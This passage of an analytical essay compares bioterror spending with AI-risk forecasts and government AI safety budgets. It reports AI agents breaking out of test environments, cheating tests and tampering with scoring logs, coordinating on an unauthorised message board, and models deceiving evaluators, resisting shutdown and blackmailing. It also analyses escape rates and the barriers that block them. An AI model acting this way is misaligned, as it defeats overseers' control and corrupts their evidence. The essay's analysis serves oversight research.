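In March 2005, 758 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of NIH, objecting that its priorities greatly favoured the pathogens of interest to biodefence. Leitenberg compared the $1.76 billion that the 2006 budget gave NIH for biodefence research with the roughly $120 million it gave for influenza, which killed an average of 36,000 Americans a year. Influenza had a long historical record, yet it received less than a tenth as much as bioterrorism. This is very hard to reconcile with the legibility explanation.

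NIAID replied that the biodefence money had been added without cutting other research. Its spending outside biodefence had grown by more than 50% between 2000 and 2005, roughly in line with the rest of NIH. It added that biodefence money also paid for work on tuberculosis, influenza and food poisoning, all of which occur naturally. Sell and Watson found the same overlap across the government. Of the $78.8 billion budgeted for civilian biodefence from 2001 to 2014, only $13.9 billion was for programmes with no other purpose. Less of the money therefore depended on terrorism alone than the label "biodefence" suggests, but the threat still helped to raise money, because studies of common infections grew faster when officials could present them as defence against attack.

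The critics could also point to two predicted attacks that did not happen. In January 2005 Senate majority leader William Frist predicted an "inevitable" bioterror attack within ten years. *Biological Threats* (2010), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reports that in 2010 a commission on weapons of mass destruction again judged it highly likely that an attack would transform life in democracies within about four years.

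Defenders of the spending answer that a count of attacks leaves out those that defences deterred. A group that expects the government to have enough vaccine, for example, may never try smallpox. The argument is sound in principle, but it cannot explain much of the low count. Attacks were also rare before 2001, when civilian biodefence spending was small, and the groups that tried hardest failed because the work was difficult.

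A better reply is that the future may not resemble the past. The National Defense University's *A Policymakers Guide* argues that effective weapons almost always get used, and that they spread after the first success, especially when people can learn the same skills in civilian industry. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Bioterror Threat*, a review of a sceptical book, objected that the book ignored how quickly biology was advancing and spreading around the world. Attackers increasingly need only knowledge, rather than the rare materials and equipment they once needed.

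A short record can also miss rare disasters, as it can with asteroids. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people were 1%, expected deaths would be 10,000 a year, but there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no such attack in the 25 years after the letters. If the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000, expected deaths would be 100 a year, and 25 years without such an attack would be almost certain. The absence of such attacks since 2001 is slight evidence for the lower figure, but it is not enough to show which budget would be reasonable.

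## Whether AI risk can be given a probability

Officials who worried about bioterrorism had one fatal attack to count, but researchers who worry about advanced AI have no past catastrophe. Many of these researchers have still estimated the chance of one. The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who helped write up the results, its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events a few years ahead. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

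The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are "far too unreliable to be useful for policy". If they are right, AI has almost no actuarial legibility, and according to the legibility explanation, research on its dangers will struggle for funding.

### The argument against the forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a democratic government limits what people may do, it should be able to justify the limit to those it burdens, such as companies that could no longer release their AI models openly. A forecaster whose probability supports the limit must therefore explain that probability in a way that could convince a sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to do that: counting, deduction and judgement.

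Narayanan and Kapoor argue that counting past cases cannot give a probability of extinction by AI because there is no useful reference class. They accept that this is a matter of degree, since even a country leaving the euro, which had never happened, resembles other failed negotiations and withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

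Deducing a probability requires a model of how the event comes about. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief is smashing six busts of Napoleon to find a hidden jewel. Once Holmes understands the plan, he can calculate the odds of catching the thief at the next house without any record of similar crimes. Narayanan and Kapoor exempt asteroids from their criticism because an impact is a purely physical process that astronomers can model. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match humans by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a brain. This assumption is far shakier than the ones astronomers make, and it does not bear on whether people would lose control of AI.

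The exemption for asteroids is a little too generous. The rate of impacts depends only on physical processes, but the death toll also depends on how societies cope with failed harvests. The National Research Council's committee assumed a figure for the death toll from large impacts.

Without a record or a theory, forecasters have only their judgement, which differs widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that it is invisible on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that these two estimates differ at least a hundredfold. A reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives a wider range for the tournament's forecasters, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, after leaving out seven people. Participants had months to persuade each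 other and earned money for doing so, but few changed their minds. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster.

A forecaster's track record doesn't justify trusting an unexplained figure for a very small risk, because Narayanan and Kapoor show that it can't reveal whether the forecaster exaggerates such risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred. Their scores on those events differ by about 0.01, so the average difference across all events is about 0.0001. Luck moves the score on a single event by about 0.3, and averaging over N events reduces that to 0.3 divided by the square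 root of N. It therefore takes roughly ten million forecasts for the effect of luck to shrink to the size of the difference in skill, and about a hundred million to be 95% sure of identifying the better forecaster. These figures are for the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts. For the Brier score, another common method, the number is about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a zero chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to overestimate. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that the burden of proof lies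 with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

They want governments to address the risk with policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. They would let policymakers use forecasts of specific milestones, such as AI's economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on those. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it either, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. The objection is fair, and the essay leaves the evidence that restrictions would raise the risk to a later essay.

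### Uses for a rough number

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. Defenders of forecasting go further and argue that policymakers can use such probabilities, because giving rough numbers forces people to be clear about what they expect and what would change their minds.

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1 in 10,000, and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. They also estimate the chance that, within three years, an AI system will copy itself onto outside computers and evade removal for a month. The sceptic says 1% and the colleague says 50%. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe can rise a hundredfold, to 1%, without contradicting the earlier figures, while the colleague's can rise no higher than 20%. If the colleague's estimate would rise to 18% after such an escape, it must fall to 2% after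 three years without one, because the estimates after these two equally likely outcomes have to average 10%. Someone who says only that the risk is "serious" is not committed to any such revision.

This is a good reason for officials to ask for numbers, but it does not help them to decide whose number is right.

Reference classes might narrow the choice of probability. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several for superhuman AI, including the arrival of a more intelligent species, earlier inventions that looked threatening, other proposed causes of extinction, and defective consumer products. The resulting estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He calls the exercise rough and considers the estimates a starting point that forecasters should adjust.

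The results depend heavily on the reference class. Extinctions that followed the arrival of humans or other dominant species gave an average of 6.7% over fifty years. Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and exploding stars, gave 0.005%, more than a thousand times less. Both classes have weaknesses. Humans wiped out large animals partly by hunting them, which may be a poor guide to what AI would do, and asteroids, unlike AI, do not pursue goals.

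Earlier inventions seem the most natural comparison, but none has caused human extinction, so the count is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. If seven past inventions count as threatening, the formula gives 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 6%. If 80 do, it gives 0.5 ÷ 81, or about 0.6%. His results for inventions range from 0.61% to 6.33%. The answer therefore depends mostly on how many past inventions someone counts as threatening.

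Freitas-Groff's exercise counts against the view that concern about AI rests only on imagination. Every way he combined his reference classes gave a chance of extinction of at least 1 in 10,000, and most of the classes gave no support for a chance above one half. The exercise does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already dismissed animal extinctions as a guide, and most of the classes concern what might happen after superhuman AI is built, not whether anyone will build it.

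### What newer panels estimate

By 2025 the tournament's organisers could check 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters who were more accurate on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result.

It also weakens another of their suggestions, that anyone who uses these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared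 with 24.6% for the experts.

Errors in forecasting the speed of AI progress probably affect extinction estimates too. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant. The figure rises to 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A superforecaster who underestimated AI progress in 2022 and accepts these figures has a reason to raise the estimate of 0.38%.

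Other recent surveys show that the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among audience members who answered nearly the same question before a public event at Harvard University. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

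Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The researchers point out that the percentages are averages of people's beliefs, not tested frequencies.

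That figure is hard to reconcile with the forecasts of the institute's 2026 panel, which also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts and superforecasters alike gave this a one in four chance of happening by 2031. The 272 experts thought one category of risk was nearly as likely to cause a disaster that killed a million people or did $100 billion of damage. Their definition included intangible harms, which may explain part of the difference. But a finance ministry that consulted both panels would have good reason to doubt that either had measured the risk.

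### Ranking AI against asteroids

Taken at face value, the forecasts imply far more expected deaths than asteroids do. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, and the population stays at 8 billion, the sum is

0.0038 × 8 billion ÷ 78 = about 390,000 deaths a year.

The table applies the same method to other estimates. The figures for the 2026 panel are minimums because they assume a catastrophe kills exactly 10% of humanity.

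| Estimate | Chance | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, median AI expert | 3% by 2100 | 3.1 million |
| 2026 expert panel, rapid AI progress | 10% by 2100 | at least 1.1 million |
| Influenza pandemics (Fan and colleagues) | | 720,000 |
| Tournament, median superforecaster | 0.38% by 2100 | 390,000 |
| 2026 expert panel, slow AI progress | 2% by 2100 | at least 220,000 |
| Freitas-Groff, lowest prior | 1 in 10,000 by 2070 | 16,000 |
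| Tournament, 5th percentile | about 1 in a million by 2100 | 97 |
| Asteroids, 2010 | | 91 |

AI would match the 91 deaths a year from asteroids if its chance of causing human extinction by 2100 were 91 × 78 ÷ 8 billion, or slightly less than one in a million. Only about one in twenty of the forecasters counted gave a figure that low. Even if the median superforecaster's estimate were 4,000 times too high, AI would still rank level with asteroids.

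Even the probability that two sceptics would call optimistic puts AI far ahead of asteroids. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor commented that this was about a thousand times higher than the figure they would call optimistic. Their figure would therefore be about 0.015%, which over the same 78 years would mean about 15,000 expected deaths a year. They were not offering an estimate of the risk.

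The ranking against influenza pandemics is less clear, because Fan and colleagues' estimate falls between the superforecasters' figure for AI and the experts'.

*Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) explains that someone choosing between threats needs to know only which is more likely, while an insurer may need an accurate figure because the price of a policy depends on it. By that standard, a research funder already has enough information to compare AI with asteroids. To rank AI below asteroids, an official would have to be confident that the chance of AI causing extinction this century is under one in a million, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument makes that claim as hard to justify as an estimate of 3%.

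The ranking lacks numbers that people trust. Astronomers can settle disagreements about impact rates with shared survey data, but forecasters of AI risk have no comparable data.

### Evidence that rivals read in opposite ways

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on an online forum, gives a mathematical reason why this disagreement may last. It calls a probability canonical if it is "stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence". The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical, even though nobody has seen a large one, because routine observations move everyone's estimate towards the same figure. According to the essay, no such observations exist for AI.

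The argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief. The odds on a theory after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under that theory divided by its probability under the rival theory. For example, someone might put the odds at 9 to 1 against a theory that gives AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when the rival theory gives it a 0.01% chance. After a year without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.99, so the odds are still about 9 to 1 against. Each such year is almost equally probable under both theories, so people keep roughly the opinions they started with.

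The essay's claim that even a thousand quiet years would not settle the matter is too strong. On the alarming theory in this example, the chance of a thousand quiet years is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the theory would be very hard to defend by then. The claim holds only for a theory in which the danger begins after AI passes some level of ability that it has not yet reached. Many people who worry about superintelligence believe something like this, so the argument applies to them, but not to every forecast of AI risk.

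Events that are not quiet may make the disagreement worse. The essay takes its two frameworks from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared it to an asteroid heading for the Earth. It then imagines a new AI model that finds many unknown flaws in software. Someone with the asteroid view would conclude that AI is outrunning human control and raise the estimate of doom. Someone with the surgery view might see a warning that will prompt governments to act in time, and lower it. Both would be reasoning correctly from their own assumptions. (The essay stresses that it uses these frameworks as illustrations and does not speak for either man.)

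As a remedy, it suggests that rivals agree in advance on an observable precursor, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power, and on which way the precursor should move their estimates. This is sensible, but the rivals must also disagree about how likely the precursor is, with the worried expecting it soon and the sceptics not expecting it at all. In the institute's 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance of the disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. Because these predictions are so similar, neither group could claim the disaster as evidence for its view of extinction.

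### What counted break-ins can supply

The incidents of 2026 are a first set of possible precursors. That summer, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that the incident involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the results, partly by tampering with its logs.

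*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) found 22 documented incidents between January 2025 and September 2026 in which agents went beyond their permitted limits or tried to. In 20 of them the agents had some effect outside those limits. All but one took place during testing, training or internal use.

The reports are good at showing where the weaknesses are. In 19 of the 22 cases, an environment that should have been sealed had an open internet connection. In at least six, the agent had been given a task that it could not complete within the rules. Bouke used OpenAI's figures to measure how much this mattered. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a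 solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47.

A developer can act on that by removing impossible tasks or letting agents give up. In another test that Bouke describes, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of impossible programming tasks, but on only 9% when it could ask a human for help. Reactor precursors were useful in the same way because they pointed engineers to particular faults.

The reports do not give a rate, because they omit how often agents tried to break the rules and failed. Bouke calculates the chance of an escape in each run by multiplying the chance that the agent tries something forbidden by the chance that the barriers let it through. In one study, agents attempted forbidden actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the barriers stopped about half of them. A developer who knew only the 41% figure could not tell whether it needed better-behaved agents or better barriers.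 Only 11 of the 102 safety evaluations that Bouke reviewed recorded blocked attempts fully enough to estimate the two chances separately.

The measured escape rate also depends on how many attempts a test allows, so the same agent will have different rates in a test with ten tries and one with a hundred. If an agent keeps trying until it escapes or finishes its task, and has a 1% chance of each on every try, it will escape within ten tries about 9% of the time. If both chances are 10%, the figure is about 45%.

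Some developers do report how many tests they reviewed. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests after some of its models broke into real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Bouke lists three such incidents the company disclosed that month, which would be about one in 47,000 tests. But the models could reach those systems only because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The rate would be much lower if every test had been properly sealed, and perhaps much higher if none had.

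Even a perfect count of break-ins would not give the rate of catastrophes. Nuclear analysts can convert a rate of incidents into a rate of catastrophes, but nobody has measured the barriers between an agent breaking into a company and an AI killing millions of people. Twenty incidents in 21 months is about 11 a year. If one in a thousand such incidents would lead to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1%. If one in a million would, the yearly risk is about 1 in 90,000. Choosing between these fractions again requires a subjective probability, which counting was meant to avoid.

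The count also depends on how closely people look. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents at major AI companies in a single review, which Bouke's list treats as one entry. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically, which would raise the count even if agents behaved no worse.

Researchers can also stage failures, since waiting for real ones would be reckless. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a score for 13 leading AI models that tracked how often each one failed in contained scenarios, for example by secretly pursuing a hidden goal. The correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. The score could help a developer compare models before releasing them, but it has been checked only against staged failures.

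### Estimates built from steps

Some researchers are trying to estimate the probability of harm from AI, as Rasmussen's team did for reactor accidents. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a threat into measurable parts and estimate each one with and without AI. They have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks.

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year. An attack has three steps, which succeed 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, so 2% of attacks succeed. That makes four successful attacks a year, and if each causes a loss of $5 million, the expected annual loss is $20 million. An AI model that raises the success rate of the last step from 10% to 30% would triple the loss to $60 million. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate such changes from a model's scores on standard tests, then run many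 simulations to turn the experts' uncertainty into a range of losses.

Cybercrime suits this method because it has a record of losses. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, and the institute's 2026 panel expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. An insurer could work with figures like these. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, so it is hard to check their models against events.

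The difficulties are greater for loss of control. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded that the methods used for reactors need major changes, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. Most current risk models also assume that their inputs are independent, although a more capable AI would probably be better at several steps of an attack. A reactor analyst who overlooks a shared power cable makes the same mistake. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be connected.

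Jackson and colleagues also warn that developers may publicise their successes more than their failures, and that some AI systems may behave differently when they detect a test. Experts cannot easily make up for weak evidence, since they estimate poorly when they have no data to start from. Building a model can still be worthwhile before anyone trusts its output, because it shows which steps matter most and where evidence is missing.

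### Restrictions and research grants

Narayanan and Kapoor aimed their argument at restrictions, especially limits on developing or openly releasing AI. A research grant costs taxpayers money but does not restrict anyone, so there is much less need for a justification that every reasonable person accepts. Governments often pay for research because they do not know how serious a problem is, as Congress did with the ozone layer.

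Much AI safety research would also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test for good policy, which is that it should help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. For example, agents entered some firms' systems in 2026, and companies need to know why agents break rules whether or not agents could ever threaten humanity.

But their argument does apply to large research budgets. They list raising spending on AI risk "by orders of magnitude" among the drastic policies that a 1% estimate would seem to require, alongside stopping AI development. Break-even analysis shows why they are worried. At Gerrard and Barber's values for a life, a programme costing $100 million a year would have to prevent between 13 and 25 deaths a year. If the chance of extinction by 2100 is only one in a million, the programme would have to remove between an eighth and a quarter of that risk, which would be hard for any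 programme. If the chance is 0.38%, removing one part in 15,000 of the risk would be enough. At that level, the same values would justify spending $1.6 trillion to $3.1 trillion a year to eliminate the risk entirely, so a large part of the federal budget would depend on a number that nobody can check.

The forecasts therefore support a modest programme much better than any particular large one. They also cannot show what research would achieve. Another reader of the essay pointed out that an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth does not depend on people, so astronomers can estimate the risk first and then ask how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI exists only because people build it, and companies already try to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. Forecasters have to guess how much of that work will happen anyway, and they rarely explain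 their assumptions.

Another reason to fund research is that it could narrow the uncertainty, but this depends on the kind of research. Another survey of experts would probably add one more estimate to a list that already runs from one in a million to 37%. Funding a record of every attempt that agents make to break their limits, including blocked attempts, would produce the data that Bouke found missing. Sceptics and worriers could then agree, before seeing the results, on what a rise in those attempts would mean.

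## Who has paid for AI safety research, and on what grounds

Governments began paying for research on keeping advanced AI safe and under human control while forecasters' estimates of the danger still differed by factors of thousands. Since 2023 Britain has committed several hundred million pounds, and the United States has given its government body for this work about $10 million a year. Foundations and AI companies have paid for much of the rest, although the companies do not publish their in-house spending. When British and American officials asked for public money, they cited expert warnings, national security, economic growth and competition with China, but not a probability of catastrophe.

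The table sets the main public commitments beside recent events. The April 2026 figure is a request, and no figure is adjusted for inflation.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK taskforce, later the AI Security Institute | £100 million | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| March 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | up to $10 million | Safety summit in Britain, November 2023 |
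| April 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | The same summit |
| June 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | Institute renamed, February 2025 |
| July 2025 | UK Alignment Project | £15 million, later £27 million | White House plan calls for control research |
| January 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | up to $10 million | Centre renamed, June 2025 |
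| April 2026 | The same US centre | $28 million requested | No new shock |
| October 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Break-ins by AI agents from July 2026 |

### Britain's reasons, from growth to security

Rishi Sunak's government announced its £100 million taskforce on 24 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. It modelled the taskforce on the one that had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and promised that it would help the country adopt AI safely and develop its own. Five weeks later, hundreds of scientists and the leaders of the main AI companies signed a statement that the world should take the danger of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came too late to influence the decision to provide the initial funding, but it affected the purpose of that funding.

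In October 2023, a week before hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that Britain would set up a permanent AI Safety Institute. He quoted the scientists' statement in his speech. He told people not to lose sleep over the danger, since some experts thought humanity would never lose control of AI, but argued that losing control would have extremely serious consequences, however unlikely it was.

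The only number Sunak's argument requires is a probability above zero. It would equally justify an institute for magnitude 8 eruptions, which no government has founded, so it cannot explain why AI got the money. Voters had been using ChatGPT for months, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead in AI as well as in managing its dangers.

The institute continued under the new Labour government, which renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. Four months later the government gave it £240 million in its spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If that sum covers the three years for which the review set day-to-day budgets, it is £80 million a year.

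In October 2026 the government added £120 million, a 50% increase. Ministers argued in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the country would gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. They cited security and growth as reasons for the funding but did not estimate how likely any of the threats was.

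Britain's latest increase in funding came three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the increase to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which it said had put governments under pressure to act. The timing suggests a response to those incidents, but they can explain only this increase, because Britain had committed £340 million before any of them happened.

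A month after the new money, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the risk. The MP Liam Byrne published Burnham's evidence to a parliamentary committee as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In the passages Burnham read out, officials wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). The government's own specialists gave their judgement in words, and the prime minister acted on it by proposing international rules.

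Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, so the monthly number was over six times its recent average. Part of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. The count is still frequency data, though for a much smaller harm than loss of control, and Burnham used it to argue that something was changing. But the institute's budget had grown without it.

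### The part that pays for control

Britain spends less on learning to control AI than the institute's budget suggests, because much of the institute's work is testing new models before their release. Its fund for alignment, which is research on making AI systems act as people intend, is far smaller. The UK government launched this fund, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had over £27 million for about 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about £450,000 a project.

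Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) quoted two reasons for the fund. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of the time and warned that highly capable systems could act in ways beyond human control. The science minister, Peter Kyle, cited a capability already demonstrated, that AI exceeded human performance in some areas. By February 2026 the government was also presenting alignment as a way to build public trust in a technology that was changing public services and creating jobs.

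It is unclear whether the fund will continue. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported in February that a second round of grants would follow later in the year, but AISI says on its web page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it promises other academic grants. A separate scheme has paid about £4 million for 20 projects on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other systems come to depend on AI, according to Cummings's *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (2026).

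The total for British spending depends on what counts. The Alignment Project alone is £27 million. The October 2026 package for AI security comes to £415 million if it includes the institute's £120 million, £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a national cyber defence scheme and £70 million for a centre that finds software vulnerabilities. Most of that package pays for using AI to defend against hackers and disease. That work may well be worth funding, but it would do little to keep an AI system from escaping its developers' control.

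### A smaller American centre with a different purpose

In March 2024, under President Biden, Congress allowed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to spend up to $10 million setting up a US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed the description of its job. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 spending law on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), and the law again provided up to $10 million.

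The administration then asked to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The $11 million is NIST's figure for 2026, which is $1 million more than Congress specified. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

The officials said the purpose was to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure American dominance over foreign competitors. The centre would also test commercial systems for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, and analyse the leading Chinese models. The presentation does not mention loss of control. The House Science Committee (2026) describes NIST's mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness, so an official there has good reason to present safety testing as help for American firms. The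 Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also supports AI research at NIST and the National Science Foundation as a way to make America more competitive.

Other proposals for the centre ranged up to $100 million a year. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that figure insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. A broader draft bill that he led with the Democrat Lori Trahan included $100 million a year for three years, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). In July the White House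 science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

The $28 million request and both $100 million proposals came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so American support for a bigger centre was already growing in both parties when the incidents began. Congress had not settled the centre's 2027 funding by the time of these proposals.

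The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, has had a small programme on safety. In 2023 it announced $10.9 million for research on the safety of AI systems that learn from data. Part of the programme's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been funding AI safety for years. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more research on how AI systems work inside and how to control them, largely because the military cannot easily rely on unpredictable systems. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that Britain's fund followed a week later.

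These sums are tiny beside what the United States spends on using AI. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), although total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. The pledge may cover several years, but it is 500 times what Congress allowed the centre for 2026.

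### A task force without a research budget

Trump responded to the incidents by announcing a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He put four officials in charge, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

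The Super Intelligence Force's announced work was to review AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days and advise on the federal government's role. It also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. This work does not include a grant programme, and because Congress has not established the Force, it must rely on existing agencies' budgets. Its recommendations, due in early 2027, could still lead to research funding.

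The incidents thus led to oversight before they led to research, much as Three Mile Island changed the nuclear regulator's priorities more than its research budget. Incident reporting might be more valuable than a modest research grant if companies also reported blocked escape attempts, which Bouke found missing from most evaluations.

Outsiders have asked the Force to do more. In *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) based their case on the scientists' 2023 statement and on laboratory tests in which models tried to deceive evaluators, resist shutdown and blackmail fictional engineers. They did not estimate how likely a disaster is. They thought the argument between safety and innovation was unlikely to be settled.

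### Canada and the European Union

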